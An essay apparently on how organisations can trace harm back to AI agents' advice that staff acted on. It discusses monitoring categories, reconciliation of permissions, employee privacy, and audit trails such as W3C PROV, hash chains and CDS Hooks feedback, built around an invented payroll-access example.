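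An agent usually reaches more people than a colleague who gives the same advice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) forecasts that people in banks, hospitals, insurers, manufacturers and ministries, acting on what a system tells them, will make most of the decisions that the leading AI models influence. At that scale, a low error rate matters more. If an agent gave 10,000 answers a week and 1.7% of them misled staff, there would be 170 mistakes a week to find.

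People who consult the same agent may also all make the same mistake, whereas colleagues tend to be wrong about different things. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes Kleinberg and Raghavan's work, errors become correlated when several institutions use one model, and the benefit of having many decision-makers disappears. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes related research by Bommasani and colleagues, who measured how far systems with shared components shut out the same individuals. Asking a second model may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found across three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes.

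Researchers disagree about how serious this is. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that using a single algorithm raises the risk of systematic exclusion, but finds it a stronger objection that a single algorithm uses information less well than several would. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Much of this work also concerns algorithms that make decisions or models that answer questions, with no person deciding whether to follow the output. If people follow advice as selectively as the pension savers did, their choices will be less alike than the advice they received.

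An agent can also repeat bad advice. If it reads an outdated page, as the tool at Amazon did, it can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks until someone corrects the page or the agent. A human colleague who learns that their suggestion took down a website will probably not make it again. However, an investigator can ask the agent the same question again and see whether the error recurs.

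The objection is right that people remain responsible for what they do with advice. In a 2026 statement on liability for AI harms, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, rejected the idea that AI operates outside existing law. David McIlwaine of Pinsent Masons said that doctrines such as negligence and causation can generally handle disputes over such harms, and that the statement focuses on human decisions around the AI. Limited permissions and change reviews also protect against mistakes whatever their source.

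It is easy to blame "user error" whatever the evidence. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants tended to hold people causally responsible even when they recognised that an autonomous AI had played a leading part. Those scenarios included intended harm, so they are only a rough guide to honest mistakes. The JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's law and technology journal, describes the human operator of an AI system as a "liability sponge" who absorbs the blame when the system fails. A company that stops its inquiry at the operator may retrain one engineer while the agent keeps giving the same wrong answer to others.

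## Where the record breaks and where monitoring would have to sit

A company that wants to correct bad advice, as well as retrain the person who followed it, has to trace a harmful change back to the answer that prompted it. Software engineers have a similar problem when a website fails, because one click can set off calls to dozens of separate programs. Each program passes an identifier to the next, so engineers can find the log entries that belong to that click. But when a person reads an answer and then types a command, the command carries no identifier linking it to the answer.

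### How a trace identifier travels

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a common format for this identifier. A program that calls another over the web adds a line called `traceparent` to its request. The standard gives this example:

`traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The line has four fields separated by hyphens. The opening `00` is the format version. The next 32 characters are the trace-id, which stays the same throughout the chain of calls. The 16 characters after that are the parent-id, which identifies one request, so each program sets a new one before calling the next. The last two characters hold flags. Only one flag has a meaning so far, and the `01` here means that the caller may have recorded its part of the trace. An engineer who searches every log for the trace-id will find the recorded calls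 in the chain, and can use the parent-ids to work out which call led to which.

If the agent in the invented dashboard example had added the contractors itself through a tool, its request could have carried such a line, and the agent's run and the change would have shared a trace-id. Instead, Dana Whitlock opened the access-control service herself. Under the W3C standard, a service that receives a request without the line creates a new trace-id, and according to the glossary, a trace may begin when someone presses a button on a website. Whitlock's click would therefore have started a second trace. An engineer looking at either trace would see a complete chain of calls, with no error or gap to suggest that the other existed.

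Traces between programs can break too. A service may restart the trace when a request comes from outside the organisation, and some systems record only a sample, such as one trace in a hundred. W3C also warns that attackers can forge trace-ids. If Whitlock had copied the agent's identifier into a change form, it would have helped an investigator but been weak evidence that the agent's answer was the reason for the change.

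### Names, delays and other organisations

The access-control service logged the change under Whitlock's name, with no sign of the agent. Such entries are even harder to interpret if a company lets its agent act with the user's own login, because the agent's changes and the person's then appear under the same name. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions a proposal by South and colleagues to give agents their own credentials by extending OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation standard. That would separate agents' actions from people's, but it would not help with Whitlock's change, because she would still be using her own login.

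People may also act on advice days after they receive it. An engineer might save an agent's answer and use it the next time the problem comes up. A reviewer matching the logs by time would then have many more answers to consider. An agent that gives 10,000 answers over a 40-hour week gives about 20 in five minutes, but 2,000 in an eight-hour day. The reviewer can narrow the search by user, unless one person asked the question and another made the change, as happened at Meta.

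After a long enough delay, one of the records needed for a match may be gone. Suppose Whitlock's company deletes its agent's log after 30 days but keeps its access-control log for several years. An investigator who discovers the payroll exposure in the autumn would find Whitlock's entry from May but not the agent's advice. Keeping the agent's log for longer would fix this but would reduce employees' privacy.

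Sometimes the advice is given in one organisation and the change is made in another. A consultant may ask their own firm's agent how to configure a client's database and pass the answer to the client's engineer, who makes the change. Neither organisation then holds both records, and they may be unable to exchange them. Rao and colleagues cite Pratt and Tanjaya, who observe that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Rao and colleagues also cite Bommasani and colleagues, who found that developers do not know how people use their models unless a deployer tells them.

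Organisations may overlook these connections when they plan their monitoring. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation deciding what its risk management should cover has no standard way to list the systems its AI depends on, or to say who is responsible where those systems meet. They argue that this creates blind spots at those points and weakens accountability further down the chain. They are mainly concerned with software from several suppliers. A person who carries advice from one system to another is even easier to leave off the list, because there may be no contract or technical interface describing the connection.

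Giving auditors more access to the AI system would not close this gap. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares the access that different auditors typically have and concludes that nobody has a complete view. A company's own teams can examine the model and its training data, while outside researchers can usually only try inputs and study the outputs. Regulators and trusted third parties tend to have partial access, though regulators sometimes have more. But all of this is access to the AI system itself. An auditor who could inspect everything about Whitlock's agent, including its model's inner workings, would still not know that group 3318 had gained forty members.

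The employer may not have an agent-level log if an employee uses a personal AI account. Rao and colleagues note that staff may do this for some questions even when their company offers an authorised tool. The AI provider then has a record of the conversation and the employer has a record of the change, but neither can normally see the other's record. A company could ban personal accounts, but it would struggle to enforce the ban on an employee's own phone.

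### What monitoring an AI system usually covers

For their report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with over 250 participants in total and reviewed 87 papers on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. They divided monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality monitoring measures whether the system continues to work as intended.
- Operational monitoring measures whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service.
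- Human factors monitoring measures how people and the system interact, including the quality and transparency of its outputs.
- Security monitoring measures where the system is vulnerable to attack or misuse.
- Compliance monitoring measures whether it adheres to laws, standards and policies.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties of the system that have wide downstream effects.

A company could collect data in most of these categories without learning about Whitlock's change. Operational data would show that the agent answered promptly. Security data would show no attack, and a compliance check would find that the agent's lookup was permitted. Functionality monitoring could have revealed the agent's error if someone had tested its answers against the company's current access rules. Human factors monitoring might have shown that engineers often accept the agent's answers without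 checking them, but a general measurement like that would not have recorded what Whitlock then did in another system.

The report also limits its scope to an AI system and its "immediate interacting components" to keep the study manageable. It doesn't discuss whether these include an access-control service that a person opens after reading an answer. They probably don't, since the agent plays no part in that step. One workshop participant came close to the problem by asking which side effects an organisation can monitor at the system and what it will miss.

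Rao and colleagues list six difficulties with monitoring human factors, more than for any other category. Functionality has five and security has one. The six include a limited understanding of how users behave and of the feedback between people and AI systems. Human factors also made up a larger share of participants' comments than of the papers' content, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject. Their evidence consists of notes and excerpts, so it indicates what practitioners find difficult but not how often monitoring fails.

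Vadlamani and colleagues apply the same six categories to audits. They say an audit of human-AI interaction should examine how people understand, trust and respond to recommendations, but that this has no good benchmarks and no clear starting point. RAND's short guide, *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*, lists similar difficulties, including linking an agent's output to business results such as the time taken to resolve a problem. The guide relies partly on vendor material and doesn't explain how to make that link.

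Ranking agents by what they have permission to do may also lead overseers to pay too little attention to advice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of delegated authority from recommendation, through reversible action with approval, to direct action. This is a sensible way to judge what an agent could do by itself, but it would be a misleading guide to the possible consequences for Whitlock's agent, which only made a recommendation but still contributed to the exposure of everyone's salary. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", in which people search where data is easiest to find. For agents, the easiest data to find are the tool calls.

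### Four places to observe the same change

An overseer could watch the agent, the system of record, the ticket or other workflow that connects them, or the outcome. The table follows Whitlock's invented change through all four, assuming her company requires a ticket for every access change.

| Place to observe | What an overseer could find | What an overseer would miss | Main cost | Who controls it |
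|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Run r-7f31, with the question, the old help page and the answer | Whether anyone followed the answer | Reviewing many harmless answers | Provider and deployer |
| System of record | Change 55902, in which Whitlock raised group 3318 from 41 to 81 members | Why she made the change | Writing and updating rules for each sensitive system | Team that runs the access-control service |
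| Ticket | The request for access, Whitlock's stated reason and the change number | The agent's part, if she left it out, and changes made without a ticket | Staff time on every change | Deployer's IT department |
| Outcome | Contractors opening payroll tables, or a complaint about a leaked salary | The cause, and access that nobody has used yet | Waiting for signs of harm and investigating rival explanations | Payroll department, though affected employees may notice first |

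Watching the agent gives an overseer the earliest chance to prevent harm. An automatic check could have warned Whitlock that the help page was two years old before she acted on it. The log already exists, so most of the expense is in reviewing it. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described comprehensive monitoring as costly, especially if a person has to take part.

Asking users for feedback may not reveal what happened after they received the advice. One concern in the NIST report is that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. Whitlock had no reason to be unhappy, since the contractors could now open the dashboard. If she had answered a survey honestly, she would have said the advice worked.

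A ticket can link the agent's advice to a change, but only if the person making the change mentions the advice when they write down their reason. Whitlock might enter "contractors need dashboard access", which is true but doesn't mention the agent. During an outage, engineers may make a change first and fill in the ticket from memory. The company could require everyone to state whether they used AI advice, but this would add work to thousands of ordinary changes, and busy people might choose whichever answer let them finish sooner.

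An overseer who watches outcomes can discover harm that nobody anticipated. Zhu and Cai argue that checking an agent's work means comparing the observed state with the goal and the relevant constraints, not just asking the model whether it succeeded. Asking a person who followed an agent's advice whether it worked is also not enough. Whitlock would have reported success because she was checking whether the dashboard opened, not who could now read the payroll tables.

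The people harmed may be the first to notice. Zhu and Cai say that affected people can be outside an agent system's boundary, since they may experience its consequences without having operated it or delegated anything to it. They need separate ways to receive notice, challenge what happened and obtain a remedy, according to the review. At Whitlock's company, they would include employees whose salaries the contractors could read. Those employees might have no connection with the agent or the sales dashboard.

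Outcomes can also be open to interpretation. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool used in the US criminal justice system to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair because its false positive rates differed by race. The developer replied that it met a different standard of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in every group. Both sides relied on the same data. An overseer therefore has to decide which outcomes count as harmful before looking at the results. This decision is easy for exposed salaries but harder for refused loans.

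### Checks placed on the resource

A check at the system of record can stop a harmful change even if no one knows where the idea came from. Suppose Whitlock's company sets a rule that no contractor may read the payroll tables. When she tries to add the contractors to group 3318, the access-control service checks who could read the tables after the change. It finds forty contractors and refuses the change, or holds it until the person responsible for payroll data decides. The same rule would stop the change if it came from an agent with write access, an intruder using a stolen login, or Whitlock following advice from a chatbot on her own phone.

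The rule has to apply to the payroll tables and not just to the group. When someone gave "analytics-readers" access to payroll, a check would have found 41 members, none of them contractors. A check on Whitlock's change alone would have found an authorised administrator adding people to a reporting group. The danger came from combining the two changes, so the service has to recalculate who can read the tables whenever someone changes the group's members or its permissions.

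In the discussion that led to his post on induced changes, Nwaneri credits a commenter, Connor Gallic, with a simpler proposal called a write checkpoint, which requires every agent action that changes something to pass a policy check before it runs. Nwaneri recommends building this first because it is practical, but it would not have applied to Whitlock's change, which no agent made. Another commenter, Andre Cytryn, argued for placing the checkpoint at the resource, because a checkpoint for one agent covers only that agent's changes. Nwaneri agreed and added that even event sourcing, which stores every change to a resource as a permanent sequence, does not by itself separate the changes an agent made from those a person made because of an agent.

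Blocking a change doesn't correct the advice behind it. If twenty engineers receive the same wrong answer and the rule blocks all twenty, the access-control team sees only what look like twenty separate mistakes. When the service refuses a change, the team could ask the engineer where the instruction came from. That is a good time to ask because the engineer probably still has the answer open and has not caused any harm they might want to play down.

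Rules on resources also cover only the harms that someone has foreseen and can express precisely. A prescribing system can refuse a dose above the maximum, but it may accept a permitted dose of the wrong drug. Strict rules can block legitimate work too, and people who are often blocked may ask for exceptions or find a way around the rules.

### How reconciliation finds what the rules missed

Reconciliation is a periodic comparison of the state a system should be in with the state it is in, whoever caused the difference. It can find changes that nobody thought to prohibit. For the payroll tables, the process would run as follows:

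1. The reviewer collects the declared permissions, meaning the access that the company intended to grant. Here, suppose a policy allows the payroll department and the 41 analysts in "analytics-readers" to read the tables.
2. The reviewer lists the actual permissions by finding every individual who can read the tables today. If the list gave only the names of groups, it would match the policy and hide the problem.
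3. The reviewer compares the two and finds a difference of forty people.
4. The reviewer takes those names to the owner of the payroll data. Whitlock can change the group's membership, but it isn't her job to decide who may see salaries.
5. The owner decides whether to remove the access or to accept it and update the policy, and records the decision.

After the decision, an investigator could trace change 55902 to Whitlock and ask why she made it. If she remembers the agent's answer, the company can correct the help page. If nobody asks, the owner may remove the forty contractors in May and find another group in June.

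Nwaneri's graph includes only access that someone has used. Reconciling it might give reviewers less to examine, but it would miss the contractors until one of them opened the payroll tables. For sensitive data, reviewers should check all the access people have, used or not.

The comparison is unreliable if the declared permissions are wrong. A company's policy may be out of date, like the help page, or the company may never have written one. A reviewer who used today's permissions as the baseline would be approving the forty contractors. In the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe, participants asked whether organisations had baselines at all, and said they needed thresholds for how large a deviation should trigger a review.

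Thresholds can also loosen over time. Nwaneri describes how a series of decisions, each within the limits, could shift a continually updated baseline until it permits what the original would have forbidden. He suggests giving control of the thresholds to someone or something with no stake in the agent's performance. Reconciliation works only where there is a definite state to declare, such as a list of who should have access to a company's payroll. A bank has no such list of the applicants it should have refused a loan.

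Nwaneri compares reconciliation to Form 13F, a quarterly filing by large US investment managers, which he describes as reconciling a fund's declared strategy with its actual exposure. The useful part of the analogy is that a regulator sets the deadline, so a manager cannot keep postponing a review of all the positions together. Nwaneri wants agents to have a similar outside deadline.

The analogy has limits. Form 13F lists certain holdings, and comparing them with a declared strategy is a separate task. Nwaneri says in reply to a comment that financial positions are discrete and dated, while the changes agents induce are neither. That is true of an engineer who gradually adopts an agent's way of configuring servers, but not of Whitlock's change, which has a number and a time. Nwaneri also acknowledges that financial auditors agree on what counts as a material change, while people reviewing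 agents do not yet have a common vocabulary for this.

A quarterly check would be far too slow for many changes of access. The exposure at Meta lasted about two hours. One check at a random time in a quarter of roughly 2,180 hours would have had about a 0.1% chance of catching it. A daily check would have had about an 8% chance, and hourly checks would have been certain to catch it. For changes that last, the interval between checks determines how long the damage can continue. If Whitlock's company reconciled its permissions only at the end of each quarter, her change of 12 May would have gone unnoticed for 49 days.

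Rao and colleagues leave open how often to monitor and whether a schedule or particular events should trigger it. The payroll tables need both. The company could recheck them whenever someone changes a relevant group, and reconcile all its systems less often to find anything the automatic checks missed. Reviewing everything often would take a lot of staff time, and reviewers given long lists of harmless differences may start approving them without looking.

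### Monitoring employees as well as agents

Widening the monitoring boundary means recording employees as well as agents. An agent's log already contains the questions staff ask, which may reveal things they would not tell a manager, such as that they do not understand a system they are responsible for. If the company links those questions to later changes, it can also see who relies on the agent most and who follows bad advice. An employee could reasonably object that the company introduced the agent to help them and is now using it to assess them.

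Removing names from the agent's log doesn't keep users anonymous once a reviewer connects chat user U-2093 with Whitlock's entry in the access-control log, and the reviewer needs that connection to trace the advice. Rao and colleagues cite a related warning from Chan and colleagues that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could help an outsider identify its user, even if the identifier itself reveals nothing. They also cite Tamkin and colleagues, who call the general problem a trade-off between privacy and granularity.

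Employees may also fear that the company will use the record to discipline them. If it does, they have a reason to leave the agent out of their tickets or ask a personal chatbot instead. The company would then know less about the advice its staff follow, even though it has more data about them. Even careful employees might stop asking questions that make them look inexperienced, including those where an outdated help page is most likely to mislead them.

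But having no link can be worse for the employee. The access-control log already names Whitlock as the person who made the change. A record of the advice would help her defend herself and make it harder for the company to dismiss the incident as user error. Whether it protects her depends on who can see the record and what they may use it for.

One way to answer the privacy objection is to record the change rather than the person's screen. The company needs to know that Whitlock added forty people to group 3318, and it already has a record of that. It doesn't need her keystrokes, her browsing history or a video of her desktop. To connect the change with the advice, it could store the identifier of the agent's answer with that record and keep the conversation in a separate log with tighter access.

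Different tasks also need different data. An administrator reversing the change needs the access-control entry but not the conversation. An analyst looking for a misleading help page could count how many rejected or reversed changes followed answers that used that page, without seeing any names. Only someone investigating a particular incident would need to connect a named person with a particular answer. Rao and colleagues mention that some monitoring tools already publish only aggregated information about users' conversations, while others keep the data inside one organisation with additional safeguards.

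The company can limit who may connect names with answers, and when. It could allow only a small investigation team to do so after a harmful change, keep the results from line managers and log each time the team makes a connection. It could also delete the links after a fixed period. Deleting them early protects employees, but an investigator would again find the change without the advice. The period should therefore depend on how long the harm might take to appear, and might need to be longer for payroll access than for a meeting-room booking.

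Employees can't easily verify these limits, because the employer controls the logs and could later change the rules. A written agreement negotiated with employees' representatives would give staff more assurance than a policy that management can revise alone, particularly if an outside reviewer could check who had looked up the links. A company should also leave most changes out of the scheme. Linking an agent's advice to every edit of a shared calendar would reveal a lot about how people work and prevent very little harm. The intrusion is easier to justify for changes to payroll access or patients' prescriptions.

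## Audit trails that connect advice to action

A company that wants to link an agent's answers to changes in payroll access has to decide what to record, who should record it and how far to trust the result. Computer scientists were working on a more general form of this problem before such agents existed. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed keeping records of the inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision and its "flow-on effects" in other systems. Scientists already record the provenance of their data, or where it came from, so that others can repeat their work, and Singh and colleagues wanted to use the same methods to hold organisations to account.

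Harm may be hard to trace to its source when the systems involved belong to different organisations, because an organisation usually can't see what happens to data after passing it on. For example, a faulty sensor sends a wrong reading, a model uses it to make a prediction, and another company's system acts on the prediction. If every organisation recorded what it received, what it did and where it sent the result, an investigator could follow the chain in either direction.

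In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) describe automated decision-making as a process that involves people and technology and extends from before the decision to after it. They argue that explanations of a model often reveal too little about this wider process. In the dashboard example, the process would include the change Dana Whitlock made after reading the answer.

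Singh and colleagues describe two ways of capturing provenance. In "disclosed" provenance, a program's designers specify what it should record and when. In "observed" provenance, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, records data moving between programs, whether or not their designers planned for it. The disclosed method misses whatever the designers didn't anticipate, and the observed method can produce enormous amounts of data. Neither would easily capture Whitlock's reason for making the change, because no data passed directly from the agent to the access-control service. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that someone may have to record an employee's intentions by hand.

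Decision provenance was a proposal rather than a working system, and tracing can be difficult even between pieces of software. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the released code for the social network X's recommender, which chooses the posts people see. They started from the finished timeline and followed each decision back through roughly 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 dead ends, where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released. They traced only the inputs to the recommendations, so their study doesn't cover what people did after reading the posts.

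### Writing the link as a graph

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a standard vocabulary for provenance. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It may be a person, an organisation or a program, so Whitlock and the company's AI agent are both agents in this sense.

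Because an entity has fixed aspects, PROV can treat a car in Boston and the same car after a drive to Cambridge as two entities. Similarly, group 3318 with 41 members and group 3318 with 81 members are two entities, and Whitlock's change is the activity between them. Starting from the result and working backwards, the graph of the dashboard example reads:

1. Group 3318 with 81 members *was generated by* change 55902.
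2. Change 55902 *used* the agent's answer.
3. The agent's answer *was generated by* run r-7f31.
4. Run r-7f31 *used* help page KB-118.

Two more statements record responsibility. Change 55902 *was associated with* Dana Whitlock, and run r-7f31 *was associated with* the AI agent.

The second and third statements together imply that change 55902 *was informed by* run r-7f31. In PROV, one activity was informed by another if it used something the other generated. In W3C's example, the writing of a celebrity article was informed by the interception of voicemails. Whitlock made the change and the reporter wrote the article, but both relied on something from an earlier activity.

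PROV has a stronger relation, *was derived from*, for when one entity influenced another. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and produced a painting, but the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. Whitlock might likewise have had the agent's answer open while following a colleague's instructions. A record could list the answer as something she used, but the group's new membership would not be derived from the answer.

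A company can use PROV to record a claim that advice influenced an action, but PROV does not specify how to decide whether the claim is true, so someone still has to judge that. PROV's definitions do rule out some links. An entity cannot have affected an activity before the activity began to use it, so an answer that Whitlock first opened at 14:30 could not have informed a change she completed at 14:26.

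PROV also has a mechanism, called a bundle, for recording where a provenance record came from. A company could use one to note whether Whitlock reported the link herself or a program inferred it from the two logs. An investigator would want to know this before relying on the link.

### A minimal record

For each sensitive change, most companies would need to record more than the order of events, but not a full graph. In the review *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) points out that a record of task B following task A does not show why the system chose B over C. Alnasir asks for at least the model version, the state of its inputs, the rule or threshold behind the decision and the branch that followed. In a scientific workflow, software often applies the rule and can log it. When a person decides, the nearest substitute is a record of how they responded to the advice.

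The following record would be enough to trace Whitlock's change in both directions. The entries are invented, and the last assumes the company found the problem at the end of the quarter.

| Field | Entry | Where it could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation identifier | r-7f31-a1 | Agent's software |
| Model version | model-2026-04 | Agent's software |
| Sources used | KB-118, last edited 3 May 2024 | Agent's software |
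| Who saw it | Dana Whitlock, 12 May 2026, 14:21 | Chat service and staff directory |
| Response | Accepted | Whitlock |
| Change identifier | 55902 | Access-control service |
| Approver | None | Access-control service |
| Later outcome | Payroll owner removed the forty contractors, 30 June 2026 | Reconciliation |

Each recommendation needs its own identifier because one run may produce several, and a person may accept one and reject another. The record should also name everyone known to have seen the answer, because someone other than the person who asked for it may act on it, as happened at Meta.

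An investigator can use the model version and the date of the help page to test whether the mistake could happen again. If someone has corrected KB-118 since May, the same question may now get a good answer, and an investigator who checked only the current page could conclude that the advice had been sound.

A person's response to the advice can be recorded as "accepted", "altered" or "rejected". If Whitlock had added only ten of the forty contractors, "altered" would explain why the change didn't match the advice. A rejected recommendation often has no change identifier, but the company should still keep the record. If ten engineers rejected the same answer, that would be good evidence that a help page was wrong, possibly before anyone had acted on the answer. If an analyst closes a security alert because of an agent's advice, the closure can be recorded as the change.

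The agent's software can record the advice at once, but Whitlock's response comes minutes later, and the outcome may not be known for weeks. Each stage should therefore be a new entry with the same recommendation identifier. If people could edit the first entry, a later reader would not know what it had originally contained.

### How hash chaining reveals tampering

A hash function calculates a short string of fixed length, called a hash, from any piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a hash that is usually written as 64 characters.

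In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function, the hash of entry *n* is:

hash *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash *n* − 1)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose a log has three entries: the agent delivers its answer, Whitlock records that she accepted it, and the access-control service records change 55902. After the payroll exposure is discovered, someone edits the second entry from "accepted" to "rejected". An auditor who recalculates that entry's hash will find that it doesn't match the stored one. If the editor replaces the stored hash as well, the new hash won't match the copy in the third entry. To hide the edit, the editor would have to recalculate every hash from the second entry onwards.

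Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash, because the calculation requires no secret. They can also delete the most recent entries, and the shorter chain will still be consistent. A company can guard against both by regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party. An auditor can then check whether the company's log still contains an entry with that hash.

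A valid chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when written. If Whitlock had clicked "rejected" by mistake, the chain would preserve the mistake. It also doesn't prove that the log is complete, because a link that nobody recorded leaves no gap, or that the advice influenced the change. Mushkani (2026) raises this last problem in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, which presents a design for tracing how members of the public influence AI projects. Tamper-evident logs can protect a file's history but don't represent influence, so the design adds explicit links from each contribution to the changes that followed.

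### Two audit trails for AI systems

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) presents a hash-chained log that covers a model from its training data to its use. Software writes many of the entries, for example when a company fine-tunes a model, evaluates it or changes its settings. People add three kinds of entry by hand: approvals, which authorise steps such as a release; risk waivers, which permit exceptions to normal controls; and attestations, which state, for example, that an evaluation is complete. Each of these entries includes the name of the person responsible and a reason.

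The design also allows for organisations that cannot share their logs. A provider can publish a signed reference to an entry and a few non-sensitive details, such as the model version. An auditor at the deployer can then check, without seeing the provider's confidential data, that the entry exists and hasn't changed. This could help when one organisation gives the advice and another makes the change, provided both keep such a log.

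Ojewale and colleagues built a small, open-source version of the log to show that developers could add it to existing software with little effort. They worked through two hypothetical cases but did not measure the log's speed or try it with auditors. In one case, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage to a customer, who follows the advice. The log would show which version of the chatbot was running and who had approved it, but the bank would still have to study other logs and interview staff to find out why the customer received that advice.

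The second case is closer to Whitlock's. An AI assistant drafts notes for doctors, and a hospital later discovers that some patients' follow-up care was delayed. Ojewale and colleagues say the hospital would need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with few edits, but their list of what the log would contain in this case doesn't mention that. The log would show whether the hospital required doctors to review the drafts, but not what the doctors actually did.

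The written framework states that where a model's outputs influence later actions, the audit trail should link those outputs to "decision points" so that reviewers can assess how far people relied on them. The working version records that the model received a request and returned a response. It has no ready-made entry for linking that response to what a person did next, so a company would have to define its own.

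*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026), a later program that builds on this work, traces a conclusion back to its evidence. It defines six types of event. A source is a document or dataset, a retrieval selects material from it, a transformation processes data, an inference is a model's output, a decision is a conclusion, and an attestation is a person's approval of an earlier event. Each event links to the events it depends on, so a reviewer can select a conclusion and see, in order, every event that led to it, along with a check that nobody has altered the log. The log can also store a confidential document's hash instead of its contents, which is enough to prove later which version the model used.

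Nakrani tested the program's speed and its ability to detect tampering. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, which is 93 times as long as the 0.24 microseconds for an ordinary list without hashes, but far less than a typical model call takes. Checking a log of 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds. Nakrani then made 2,000 random alterations, split equally among edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings, and the program detected all of them. As Nakrani acknowledges, this result follows from how a hash chain works, so it mainly confirms that the software has no obvious fault.

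These tests suggest that writing the records takes little computing time. At 22 microseconds each, 10,000 records would take less than a quarter of a second. The difficulty is getting the right information into them. AuditWeave has no specific event for a later change in another system, and its two ready-made connectors cover AI retrieval and data processing. An attestation would show that Whitlock had approved the agent's answer, but not that she then added forty people to a group. Her company could write a connector for its access-control service, but someone would still have to link the change to the answer.

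### How clinical systems report back

Health software already has a standard way to supply part of that link. *CDS Hooks*, a clinical decision support (CDS) standard from the health data standards organisation HL7, describes how an electronic patient record can request advice from another program while a clinician is working, and how that program can receive feedback on what happened to its advice. The advising program does not have to use AI.

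Suppose a doctor is about to sign a prescription. The patient-record system sends the advice service some details of the case and a unique identifier for the request, so two prescriptions in a row have different identifiers. The service should reply within about half a second with one or more "cards". A card may give information or offer a suggestion that the doctor can accept or reject. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksResponse* also allows, but doesn't require, each card to have its own identifier for logging and feedback.

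The patient-record system can then send a feedback message to the service. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* requires the outcome to be "accepted" or "overridden". If it is "accepted", the message must list the suggestions the doctor accepted. Any explanation of an override must contain a stated reason, a comment or both. Vetter's *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion* (2020) explains that when a doctor dismisses a card without comment, the outcome is also "overridden", but with no reason attached. The service can offer a list of likely reasons in advance so that the doctor doesn't have to write one.

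The reasons people give for overriding an agent could help correct its bad advice. If a service recommends a lower dose because of an old kidney test, and several doctors override it because newer tests are normal, its operator has good reason to check whether the service is using out-of-date results.

In *Hook-response* (Cardon, 2019), a developer asks why the standard has no way to report that a clinician applied a suggestion. Another participant replies that an "analytics endpoint" used to do this, but it was removed in 2018 because he had heard that services weren't using it. HL7 later reintroduced the feature as the feedback message. A company that builds a similar channel for its AI agent should therefore make sure that someone reads the messages.

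The standard is less detailed than the minimal record. It has no outcome for advice that a clinician altered. In 2021 a developer also complained that the message gave only the identifier of an accepted suggestion. Strickland (2021), in *AcceptedSuggestion Enhancement Request*, gives the example of a service that suggests a broad category of diagnosis, within which the clinician chooses a specific diagnosis. The message would show that the clinician accepted the category but not which diagnosis they chose.

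Purely informational cards contain no suggestion to list, so the rules appear to leave no way to report such a card as accepted. If a doctor read a warning and wrote a different prescription because of it, the service would not learn that the warning had worked. Even when a doctor accepts a suggestion, showing whether the patient benefited requires separate evidence.

The arrangement works because the advice appears in the same system where the doctor writes the prescription. Whitlock read the agent's answer in a chat window and made the change somewhere else. Her company could add a button to the answer that opens the access-control service with the proposed change filled in and the recommendation identifier attached. Whitlock would still check the change and submit it under her own name, and the service could report whether she had accepted, edited or cancelled it. The button would not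 cover anyone who read the answer and made the change by hand.

### Labels on AI-assisted code

Software developers can attach similar information to their code. Git, the most widely used version-control system, stores each set of changes as a "commit" with an author and a message. The message can end with a "trailer", a labelled line such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by a name. Some coding agents add themselves this way. Agent Trace, an open specification, can also identify which lines of a file came from an AI system and point to the conversation that produced them.

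A developer who finds a faulty line can use these labels to learn whether an AI system wrote it. The labels are less useful for tracing advice. If an engineer asks an agent why a website is slow and then writes the fix by hand, there are no AI-written lines to label. For the same reason, such labels would not have revealed the advice behind Amazon's incident.

A company could invent a trailer for advice, such as `Advised-by: r-7f31-a1`, but engineers would have to remember to add it and could also remove it. Git links commits by hash, but developers routinely tidy up their work by rewriting their own recent commits, with new hashes, before anyone else has a copy. A hash chain therefore offers little protection until someone else holds a copy of the latest hash.

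### Declared and inferred links

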